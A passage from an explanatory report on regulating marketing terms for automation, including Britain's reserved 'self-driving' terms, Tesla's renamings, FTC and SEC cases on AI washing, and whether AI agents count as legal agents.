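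The emergency test is the most useful one for the owner. If a child runs into the road and the car does not brake, he must brake himself. At Level 3 or above, the system would have to brake. However, a professional test driver in a Level 4 prototype has the same duty as the owner, so the test shows what the human must do but not which rules the maker should follow.

If regulators accept the maker's declaration that the car is Level 2, the maker needs no autonomous-vehicle permit in California and does not have to report minor collisions to NHTSA when a vehicle is towed. Koopman's proposal would regulate the car like a Level 3 system, though the owner would still have to watch the road. California's new definition falls between the two. If the maker had promised investors that a later version of this feature would let owners sleep on the way to work, the DMV could use that promise as evidence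 that the car was already an autonomous vehicle.

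## Laws that reserve words for authorised products

The California DMV took more than three years to establish that two of Tesla's product names were misleading. A legislature can avoid most of this kind of dispute by choosing the words in advance and reserving them for officially approved products. In Britain, it can already be an offence to advertise a vehicle for hire as a taxi without a taxi licence. From 7 January 2027, Britain will similarly restrict "self-driving" and seven other terms.

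### The eight restricted terms

Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary specify terms that businesses may use only for authorised automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The final version has the same eight terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that Parliament had until 17 October to object but let the regulations stand.

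The draft restricts "automated" and "autonomous" only when they describe "a vehicle as a whole", because carmakers have long applied such words to gearboxes and brakes. Advertising "our autonomous hatchback" would therefore be an offence, but advertising "automated windscreen wipers" would not. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government's later explanation also covers descriptions of the vehicle's overall driving capability. This matters for a phrase such as "a car with autonomous capability", where the adjective does not strictly describe the car.

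Grammatical variants such as "self-driven" and "drove itself" count too, as does any word that people would be likely to mistake for a restricted term. A business commits the offence only if it uses such a term to promote or supply an unauthorised vehicle, or equipment (including software) for one, to people who could be expected to see the term in Great Britain. The prosecution does not have to show that the wording was likely to mislead anyone, and a company can commit the offence from anywhere in the world.

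The wording must also be directed at "end-users", meaning people who use the vehicle on the road for reasons unconnected with developing, making or supplying it. The Act doesn't mention investors, but CCAV reads this definition as excluding communications between developers and investors. Under that reading, a carmaker can tell a pension fund that its cars will soon be self-driving. A chief executive who makes the same prediction on social media to promote the cars is more likely to breach the restriction, because the Act treats a message as directed at end-users if its audience is likely to include them.

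Under this definition, a developer may invite passengers to a "self-driving trial" with a safety driver on board, because the passengers do not control the vehicle. Offering car owners a trial of unauthorised "self-driving software" would be an offence. Koopman complained that Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers. Section 78 would stop a company from calling its unauthorised software self-driving, but not from using customers as test drivers.

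The Act provides three defences, and the accused has to prove them:

- The term could not reasonably have been understood as referring to automation, as with a "self-drive van for hire".
- The business aimed the term only at people outside Great Britain and took all reasonable precautions, either to keep it from British users or to make clear that it was not meant for them.
- The business neither makes nor supplies the product, another business wrote the advertisement, and it had no reason to suspect an offence. A newspaper could rely on this until the regulator notified it about the advertisement.

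The maximum penalty is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Directors and managers are personally liable if they consented to the offence or if it resulted from their neglect. The government can also seek an injunction or a corrective statement in the civil courts. For a large carmaker, general consumer law may be the more immediate threat. Morgan Lewis points out that the Competition and Markets Authority can impose a penalty for misleading advertising without going to court first, up to 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater.

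### The confusion offence

Section 79, which is due to take effect on the same day, covers any commercial communication, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse end-users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally" on British roads. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately. The section is not limited to carmakers, so an insurance advertisement that showed an unauthorised car driving itself could be an offence.

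The court must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot travel in this way, so a company cannot defend itself by proving that its car drives well without supervision. It can escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion, a defence that section 78 does not offer for advertising aimed at British drivers.

It remains unclear how much confusion is too much. When the government consulted on the list, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's independent advertising regulator, asked what "confusing" end-users would mean and whether the "average consumer" of UK consumer law, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, would be relevant (ASA, 2025). The ASA currently considers whether an advertisement would cause that consumer to make a decision about a purchase, even one as small as clicking on a link. Section 79 has no such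 requirement, which makes sense for a safety law, because someone who has only borrowed a car may still look away from the road. The ASA also said that it was not equipped to prosecute. It requires advertisers to substantiate their claims and can have an advertisement changed or removed, which is quicker than a criminal trial.

### Three test cases

Suppose a company advertises an unauthorised car to British buyers in three ways.

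| Marketing | Section 78 (restricted terms) | Section 79 (confusion) |
|---|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Offence | Probably an offence |
| "Autonomous emergency braking" | No offence | Normally no offence |
| Video of a driver with hands off the wheel | No offence | Depends on the rest of the video |

CCAV discusses a car sold as "self-driving" but "under human supervision", a case nearly identical to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and concludes that the caveat makes no difference. California's long dispute about whether a disclaimer can correct a misleading name would therefore not arise in Britain. CCAV applies the same reasoning to "future self-driving capability, subject to regulatory approval". By that reasoning, Tesla would commit an offence if, once the restrictions take effect, it repeated to British buyers its old claim that its cars had the hardware for "full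 self-driving capability". Nobody would need to prove which buyers had read the claim.

Under section 79, the word "(Supervised)" would count in Tesla's favour. But the survey by Moss and colleagues would help the prosecution, because many respondents misunderstood the name even with that word attached. Moss and colleagues also found that people who thought self-driving cars were already on sale in Britain mostly named Tesla as the maker.

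"Autonomous emergency braking" describes one feature, and CCAV considers the phrase widely used and not confusing. But the exception is narrow. Calling a lane-keeping feature an "automated driving assistant" would apparently be an offence, despite the word "assistant", because "automated driving" is restricted without qualification. An advertisement might lawfully use each of the phrases "autonomous steering", "autonomous braking" and "autonomous lane changes" and still breach section 79 by suggesting that the car drives itself.

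The video contains no restricted term. Section 78 can extend to symbols and marks, but the government has not listed any. Under section 79, whether the driver appears to be watching the road matters more than where his hands are. A video of a driver watching the traffic with his hands in his lap accurately depicts the use of some hands-free assistance systems. If he is smiling with his hands behind his head, like the driver in Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive guide, viewers could easily conclude that the car needs no supervision. A clear caption might keep the video lawful, but it could not excuse the use of a restricted term.

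### California and China

California also restricts product names, but its law does not list reserved words. Section 24011.5 of the state's Vehicle Code, in force since January 2023, applies to partial driving automation, SAE International's former name for Level 2. Makers and dealers may not name or market such a feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can function as an autonomous vehicle. They must also give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and cannot do. A company that declares its system Level 2 therefore avoids the state's autonomous-vehicle permit but is restricted in what it may call the product.

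This rule bans any misleading name, so a seller cannot get round it by inventing a new word. The disadvantage is that lawyers have to argue over whether each name is misleading. Under the British list, a company's lawyer can work out in a few minutes whether the company may use "self-driving".

China has used both methods. In February 2025 its industry ministry prohibited makers from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested autonomous driving. After a fatal Xiaomi crash in March, the ministry's guidance named phrases to avoid, including "smart driving" and "intelligent driving". Both phrases are vaguer than anything on the British list, and officials seem to have been responding to the words Chinese sellers used.

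Tesla has changed the name of "Full Self-Driving" in China at least twice. Tangermann's *Tesla Forced to Change Name of “Full Self-Driving” in China* reports a change to "Intelligent Assisted Driving". By May 2026 the company had changed the name again, to "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026).

### Regulation 171 and Tesla's new European name

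In Europe, Tesla faced pressure through the vehicle approval process. United Nations Regulation 171 sets technical requirements for "driver control assistance systems", which leave the driver responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

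RDW stated when it announced the approval that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. The system temporarily locks out drivers who remain inattentive. The authority's head of type approvals also stressed that the product was driver assistance "despite its name", according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). RDW therefore classified the system correctly and publicly corrected the impression its name gives, but approved it with the name unchanged.

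In early October, Tesla's European websites began using "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport minister had called the old name "somewhat misleading", and the new one also applies in Britain, as TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) describes the change as a calculated move to win approval across the European Union. That is plausible, because Tesla changed the name when it needed other countries' votes and kept the old one where no such vote was pending.

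EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to authorise Tesla's system, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group. France intends to vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). Despite the system's new name, the European Commission wants safety-related changes to it first, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). ETSC had already objected in April, in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), that the system appeared to do more than even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171 provide for, an objection that an accurate name does not address.

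### Euphemisms, ageing lists and free speech

Sellers can get around a list of reserved words by using other words. Respondents to the British consultation proposed adding "robotaxi" and "AI driver", but the government left both to the confusion offence, according to Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles*. Automation levels are not on the list either, although the transport-technology group ITS UK (2025) recommended that companies apply Levels 3, 4 and 5 correctly. A company that advertised an unauthorised car as "Level 4" would risk only the confusion offence in section 79.

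The most surprising omission is "Autopilot", the name that misled the most drivers in the IIHS survey. CCAV reasons that a company might be able to use it without misleading anyone, and that the harm may come from the marketing as a whole. This is fair to sellers, but disputes over "Autopilot" will require evidence about what drivers understand, much like the one in California. The British scheme's protection against suggestive names that it does not reserve therefore depends on section 79, which no court has yet tested.

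A list of restricted words also goes out of date. The restrictions will start 19 months after the government opened its consultation in June 2025, whereas Tesla can rename a product on its website in days. Ministers say they will keep the list under review, and they can add a term by regulation without a new Act, but they will probably always be behind the advertisers. Words can also become less misleading over time. "Autonomous" had already become harmless in "autonomous emergency braking", so the drafters needed an exception for single features.

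The free-speech objection is strongest where the law forbids a true statement. A television advertisement for an unauthorised car could not include the statement "we have applied for authorisation to allow it to drive itself", even if it were true. CCAV argues that viewers do not absorb every detail and may remember only that the car was associated with self-driving. That is a reasonable prediction, but the ban would be harder to defend in the United States, where the Constitution gives truthful advertising more protection. California's rule is safer in this respect because it applies only to misleading language.

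In *AVs* (2025), the industry group techUK supports reserving the words in principle but worries about material meant for others that the public can also see, such as a developer's website for business partners. It describes a bus company employee who sees a "self-driving vehicle" sticker on a trial vehicle and believes the vehicle is authorised, and it asks whether the bus company could count as an end-user. These are real uncertainties in a criminal law, but official guidance could settle many of them. The burden on speech still looks modest, since a seller can describe everything an assistance system does without using any of the eight terms. According to the minister's letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), major developers of automated vehicles welcomed the proposal. They have a commercial reason to support it, because the law stops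 sellers of cheaper driver-assistance products from using the most attractive words.

### Why the word needs an authorisation

Section 78 is easy to apply because a court only has to check whether the vehicle has official approval, not decide what "self-driving" means. Officials make the harder judgement earlier, when they use engineering evidence to decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The maker's choice of SAE level does not settle the question, so Britain avoids much of California's self-classification problem.

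Laws that reserve words for authorised products depend on how well the authorisation works. Britain's authorisation scheme is unfinished, and CCAV aims to complete it in the second half of 2027. The government was still consulting on the scheme's safety principles in June 2026, as Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft principles call for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Until the scheme opens, a company can use the restricted terms only for a vehicle that the government has listed under a 2018 statute as able to drive itself safely.

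A maker whose car can drive itself will therefore have to wait for government approval before telling British customers so. If approvals are slow, the law will block accurate descriptions as well as false ones. Careless approvals would be worse, because drivers may trust the word "self-driving" more once they know that the government controls its use.

The same dependence limits how far legislators can copy the method for other AI products. No authority certifies software as "agentic" or as AGI, so a statute that reserved either word for authorised products would in effect ban it from advertising until an authorisation existed. Creating one would require a definition and a test, which neither word currently has.

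## Overstated claims in the marketing of AI software

When an AI product has no official approval on record, a regulator that suspects exaggeration has to compare the company's claims with the product. Lawyers call it AI washing when a seller overstates how much AI a product uses or what its AI can do.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings many of these cases under a general ban on deceptive business practices. According to Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a law firm's guide, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision to buy. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without evidence has therefore broken the rule, even if the figure later proves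 correct. An investigation covers what the seller said, what a buyer would take it to mean, what evidence the seller had and what the product did.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold an online subscription, at one point for $36 every two months, for help with legal problems such as parking tickets and small claims. It advertised the service as "the world's first robot lawyer". Its website displayed a quotation, attributed to the Los Angeles Times, calling the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to that of human lawyers. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website for young contributors.

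"Robot lawyer" has no legal definition, and few customers probably expected the software to be licensed to practise law. The FTC therefore considered what the phrase would lead customers to expect, and concluded that DoNotPay had claimed its software could apply the law to a customer's own facts, avoid pitfalls such as missed filing deadlines, and find legal violations on a business's website. These claims are specific enough to test. The rest of DoNotPay's advertising supported this reading by warning customers against "iffy" letter templates and promising a "rock-solid" letter tailored to their case.

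The product did much less. If an assault victim chose the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings whatever the customer typed. Finally, it produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly. The letter resembled the templates that DoNotPay had told customers to avoid.

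DoNotPay also had little evidence for its claims. It had not tested whether the legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired lawyers to do so.

The FTC's charges depended on how precise the claims were. It alleged that the comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to decide how well the software did a lawyer's work. It alleged that two narrower claims were false: that the service could check a website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, and that a subscription included certain features, which were sometimes unavailable.

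DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, such as tests that qualified people have carried out objectively using methods their profession accepts. This requirement also covers claims about any other professional service, such as accounting.

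The FTC's DoNotPay order lets the company make a claim only if it has collected evidence for it, but does not ban the phrase "robot lawyer". Britain, by contrast, restricts the term "self-driving" to vehicles with official approval. The FTC's method is easier to apply to software because it doesn't require an approval scheme. But it worked well here partly because buyers know roughly what a human lawyer does and can use that as a standard of comparison. There is no equally familiar standard for an "agentic" product.

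### Accuracy figures, earnings and a tool that did not exist

Numerical claims are easier to check. According to the website State of AI, Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the actual figure was 53%. A detector's accuracy depends on the text used to test it, since it may do well on student essays and badly on ordinary web pages. The FTC has barred IntelliVision from making deceptive claims about its facial-recognition software.

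Many of the other cases are mainly about promised income. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) counts twelve FTC cases on AI washing between 2024 and August 2025, seven of which apparently involved business opportunities or coaching. Click Profit, for example, promised to create and run online stores for customers using an "AI-backed bot". In a proposed settlement, its operators agreed to be banned from selling business opportunities and to accept judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, both partly suspended. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports that the FTC resolved a case against another company, Growth Cave, in January 2026. These cases add little to the law on capability labels, because the FTC can win by showing that buyers did not earn the promised income, regardless of what the AI could do.

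In May 2026 the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of selling a tool that did not exist. The firms had told small businesses that an AI service called "Active Listening" picked up relevant conversations from smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and instead resold email lists at a large markup. The FTC (2026) finalized the settlements, which totaled $930,000, in August.

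Case counts suggest that scrutiny of AI claims has not intensified since the FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, although Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that, if anything, it has. DLA Piper counted the Cox Media case as the thirteenth, and Troutman still gave a total of 13 in late August 2026, so the FTC had apparently brought only one new case in a year. Fleischaker's figure of more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's count of four by late August of that year. Law firms may define AI washing differently, but they also have a commercial reason to describe the risk to their clients as growing.

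### "AI agents" that needed a script

The FTC's case against Air AI, which sold telephone software and business coaching, came closest to testing the language of AI agents. DLA Piper thought it might be the first consumer-protection action over the marketing of agentic AI. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that Air AI had promised to replace sales representatives with AI agents. The company claimed that its software could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications", and needed no management.

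According to the FTC, the software often could not place a call to a business, schedule an appointment or take down an email address. One customer spent months trying to build an agent that could answer questions about floor plans for a building company. The agent read out parts of the script that were not meant for callers, hung up on people and invented answers to questions he had not scripted. Customers had to write an answer in advance for every possible question. Software that needs a person to prepare each answer is not acting "autonomously" in the sense of acting with limited human direction.

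The FTC did not ask the court to decide what "autonomously" or "AI agent" meant. Its two charges under the general deception law concerned promised earnings and refunds. The software's performance was part of a separate charge under the telemarketing rules, which forbid sellers to misrepresent what a product does. A court could have upheld that charge on the failed phone calls alone.

Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The settlement included a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, but most of the judgment was suspended because the company and its operators could not pay. They had to pay $50,000, while the FTC said customers had lost roughly $19 million. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether it is misleading to advertise software as "agentic", "autonomous" or an "AI agent".

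### The Rytr reversal

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce consumer reviews, among many other things. In 2024 the FTC had accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and banned it from offering the service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers and could discourage innovation.

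Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency decided that the facts in its original complaint did not amount to a violation. It also found that the order did not benefit consumers and so unduly burdened AI innovation. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the FTC to look for such orders and to change or withdraw them where appropriate.

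The reversal does not protect companies that exaggerate, because the FTC had never accused Rytr of overstating what its tool could do. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency's promise to keep pursuing those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Holland & Knight (2026) call this a "dual approach", in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can actually do but still brings cases about false descriptions of them. Ferguson's record fits this account, because he was one of the five commissioners who voted unanimously to approve the DoNotPay order.

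The largest AI companies may now face similar questions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC sent the subpoenas in October 2026. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials as well as internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found either company's advertising misleading.

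### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, treats AI washing as a form of misleading investors. State of AI reports that the SEC's first two AI-washing settlements, in March 2024, were with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its machine-learning models. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

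In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. State of AI describes this as the first AI-washing action against a publicly traded company. Presto had not disclosed that its early systems ran on another company's technology. It also claimed that a later version removed the need for human order-takers, but people still had to help with the great majority of orders.

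In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases for the app's users. According to the prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the true rate of automation was effectively zero. A court could test these allegations without defining AI, by checking whether contractors or software had entered the customers' details.

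A shopper who receives the right shoes may not mind that a hidden worker typed in the address. But investors care about hidden human labour because they expect software to handle a million orders for little more than the cost of a thousand, which would be impossible if each order needed a worker.

### Apple's late features

In *Landsheft v. Apple*, consumers sued Apple, alleging that it had advertised Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that was supposed to include a more capable Siri assistant, before important parts of it were ready. They said in their complaint that they had paid extra for iPhones on which Apple Intelligence was "significantly limited or entirely absent".

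In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed settlement of $250 million, Troutman reports. It covers about 37 million phones bought between June 2024 and March 2025, with expected payments of $25 to $95 per phone. If every eligible buyer claimed, the payment would be less than $7 per phone, so the estimate depends on most buyers not claiming. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the advertisements were misleading.

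The buyers did not have to argue about what counts as "intelligence", because a feature is either on the phone at the time of sale or it isn't. Fleischaker similarly distinguishes statements about what a product can do now, which need evidence now, from statements that a company is working on something, which may carry less risk. Elon Musk's prediction of a driverless trip across America was openly about the future, whereas an advertisement for a phone already on sale is more likely to suggest that the features come with it.

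### Why "no human involved" is easier to disprove than "agentic"

"No human involved" is a statement of fact that staff records can disprove, whereas a seller can defend "agentic" under several definitions. For example, software that fails at every task a customer gives it could still pass Osmond and Jego's test of running in a loop.

In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising. Troutman explains that if a claim is literally false, such as "AI-powered" for a product with no AI in it, the court can presume that it deceived customers. If the claim is only ambiguous, the company suing must show how customers understood it, typically with a survey.

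Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software and makes four claims about it.

| Claim | What a challenger would need |
|---|---|
| "No person handles your invoices" | Records of staff handling them |
| "98% of entries are correct" | A test on a fair sample of invoices |
| "Works like a human bookkeeper" | A list of what bookkeepers do, and a test of each task |
| "Agentic bookkeeping" | Evidence of what buyers think "agentic" means, and then a test of that |

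A survey may find that buyers have no clear idea what "agentic" means. It would then be difficult to prove that the word misled them, even though it told them nothing useful. The software's seller might also call the word puffery.

Vague words are still risky for sellers, because the FTC also considers what an advertisement implies. Troutman gives the example of a financial platform called "NeuralAdvisor", whose name could amount to a claim about AI even with a disclaimer in the small print. The surrounding text can also give a vague word a definite meaning. Air AI promised that its agents would replace sales staff and need no management, so buyers could tell what its "agentic telephony" was supposed to do. If it had advertised only that phrase, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

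### Whether existing deception law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that the FTC acted against claims about "robot lawyers" and AI agents without a new statute or an agreed definition of either term. Unlike a list of restricted terms, a general ban on deception also covers terms coined later. It applies to claims made to businesses, which were the subject of seven of the FTC's eight most recent cases by DLA Piper's count. Investors, customers and competitors can sue too. The advertising industry's own review body, the National Advertising Division, has criticised companies for promoting AI features before release and for demonstrations that exaggerate performance, according to Fleischaker, although its decisions are not legally binding.

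Critics can object that this kind of enforcement is slow and recovers little money. The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the chief executive promised to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer, but the phrase was still in the service's app-store listings in November 2023. The FTC's order came more than a year after that. The FTC also has limited power to recover money. DLA Piper explains that if Cox Media had not settled, the agency would have had to win a case in its own administrative system and then bring a second one in federal court.

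Settlements also leave other companies with little guidance. DoNotPay, Air AI and Cox Media all settled, so no judge explained where exaggeration becomes deception. A new majority at the FTC can also withdraw an order that an earlier one approved, as it did in the Rytr case.

These are good reasons to give the FTC more staff and a quicker route to compensation, but weaker reasons to define "agentic" by statute. Air AI's customers would have lost their money under any definition of the word. Existing law covers the false statements of fact that caused most of the harm in these cases, and its main weakness there is enforcement.

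It does much less to make vague words informative. A modest addition would require companies that sell software as "autonomous" or "agentic" to state which steps need human approval and whether their own staff do any of the work. Such a notice, similar to the one California requires for Level 2 features, would let buyers compare products and give the FTC specific statements to check. Buyers might ignore it, as many drivers ignore their manuals, but a business spending $30,000 on telephone software has more reason to read it.

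## What "agent" means to engineers and to courts

Engineers use "agent" to mean a kind of software and lawyers use it to mean an authorised person, so they ask different questions about the same product. If a company sells "an agent that shops for you", an engineer will check whether the software can search, choose and pay, while a lawyer will ask whether the customer owes money for whatever it orders. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes a British judge who was already complaining in 1897 that no word was more "commonly and constantly abused" than "agent".

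Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective investors in November 2026 that it was unclear when an AI agent's actions could "create binding legal obligations" for its user (quoted in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

### Authority and the principal's liability

Suppose a restaurant owner sends a buyer to the fish market. The owner is the principal and the buyer is the agent. If the owner says "spend up to £200", the buyer has express authority to do so. The buyer also has implied authority to do whatever normally goes with the job, such as paying a porter.

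Apparent authority protects the fishmonger. If the owner has paid the buyer's bills at the stall for years and then privately sets a £200 limit, a fishmonger who unknowingly exceeds it by selling the buyer £300 of fish can still make the owner pay. The fishmonger's belief that the buyer has authority must be reasonable and must come from the owner's words or conduct, not just from the buyer's claim.

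If the buyer acts within any of these kinds of authority, the contract is between the owner and the fishmonger. Otherwise the owner generally owes nothing, and the fishmonger has to seek payment from the buyer. Blycha and colleagues note that principals who want to avoid paying therefore tend to argue that there was no agency or that the agent exceeded its authority.

Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports on a current lawsuit in which the plaintiff wants OpenAI held to a contract that ChatGPT tried to sign. Under the ordinary rules of apparent authority, she would have to show that OpenAI itself, not just the chatbot, led her to believe that ChatGPT could sign for the company, and that looks difficult.

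### Why software does not count as a legal agent

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by a body of judges, professors and lawyers. It defines agency as a relationship in which both sides consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent also owes the principal loyalty. The Restatement excludes computer programs, which it calls "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

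Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that the Restatement limits its position to programs "at present" and cites only one article in support, although earlier scholars had argued the opposite. In 1997, for example, John Fischer proposed that if a business uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer points out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions, so unpredictable behaviour is no reason to exclude software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

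By contrast, Anthony Bellia argues that a relationship between a person and a bot with "actual authority" would be unrecognisable as agency. Simon Chesterman's objection is more practical and seems the strongest. A principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, so if software were a legal agent, its user would have an excuse exactly when the software did something unexpected. A human agent who exceeds his authority can be sued, but software has no money to pay damages. Scherer's point about discretion does not solve this problem.

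The law can treat non-humans as persons, as it does with companies, and a company can be a legal agent. But a company can own assets, and it acts through directors whom a court can punish, whereas Blycha and colleagues observe that "you cannot put an AI system in jail".

### What agency law can still offer

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to software, though he does not argue that AI agents are legal agents. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction does not cover which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. The law of human agents has dealt with such gaps for centuries, through rules on authority, loyalty, delegation and sharing information.

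The usual ways of enforcing those rules work less well on software. An employer can offer a human agent a bonus, check the work, and dismiss or sue the agent for misconduct. Kolt argues that financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goal, that people may be unable to monitor thousands of rapid actions, and that it is unclear how anyone would penalise the software. He therefore wants more visibility into how these systems operate, and rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use them.

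Agency law is thus more useful to someone designing an AI agent than to a judge deciding who pays. A designer can set a spending limit and make the software ask when an instruction is unclear. Blycha and colleagues add that technical permission differs from legal authority. A saved password lets software enter an account, but it doesn't show that the account holder agreed to a particular purchase. They propose a public registry that would link each AI agent to a responsible person and a machine-readable record of its authority. Although they are promoting their own design, the gap they describe between permission and authority is real.

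### Regulators' conflicting definitions

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deliberate, since a definition based on how software is built would need constant updating. The Act instead covers "AI systems" that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes both software that asks for permission before every action and software that never does.

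Most of the duties then depend on what the software is used for. An agent that answers customers' questions mainly has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. An agent that ranks job applicants is in the Act's high-risk category, with much heavier duties, even if both run on the same model. The EU therefore does not have to decide what counts as an agent, but companies still have to work out how the general rules apply to software that plans its own steps. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on this.

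Osmond and Jego report that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, acknowledges that "agentic AI" has no formal legal definition. NIST, the US standards agency, does not define it separately either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as an orchestrator that coordinates several AI agents. The G7 countries focus on "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", regardless of which tools those models can use.

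The same product can fall into different categories under these descriptions. A single program that books flights and runs on an old, cheap model is agentic by Osmond and Jego's test, because it uses tools in a loop. It is an AI agent but not agentic AI under the European supervisor's description, and it falls outside the G7's category.

Osmond and Jego also object to the AI Act's division of responsibility between a "provider" and a "deployer". They argue that if a shop takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database, the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for the result. Nannini and colleagues reply in effect that the Act regulates the model and the finished system separately, so the model's developer and the agent's builder each have their own duties. That seems workable for regulatory compliance, but it doesn't settle who compensates an injured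 customer.

### Grading autonomy instead of naming it

A graded scale can convey more than the single word "agentic". ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, has a scale of automation somewhat like the SAE levels for cars. The right-hand column applies the ISO/IEC scale to a shopping assistant.

| Level | Name | What a shopping assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing; the user searches and pays |
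| 1 | Assistance | Suggest products |
| 2 | Partial automation | Fill the basket, while the user controls the purchase |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Make the purchase while the user stands by to take over |
| 4 | High automation | Handle some purchases alone, such as repeat orders |
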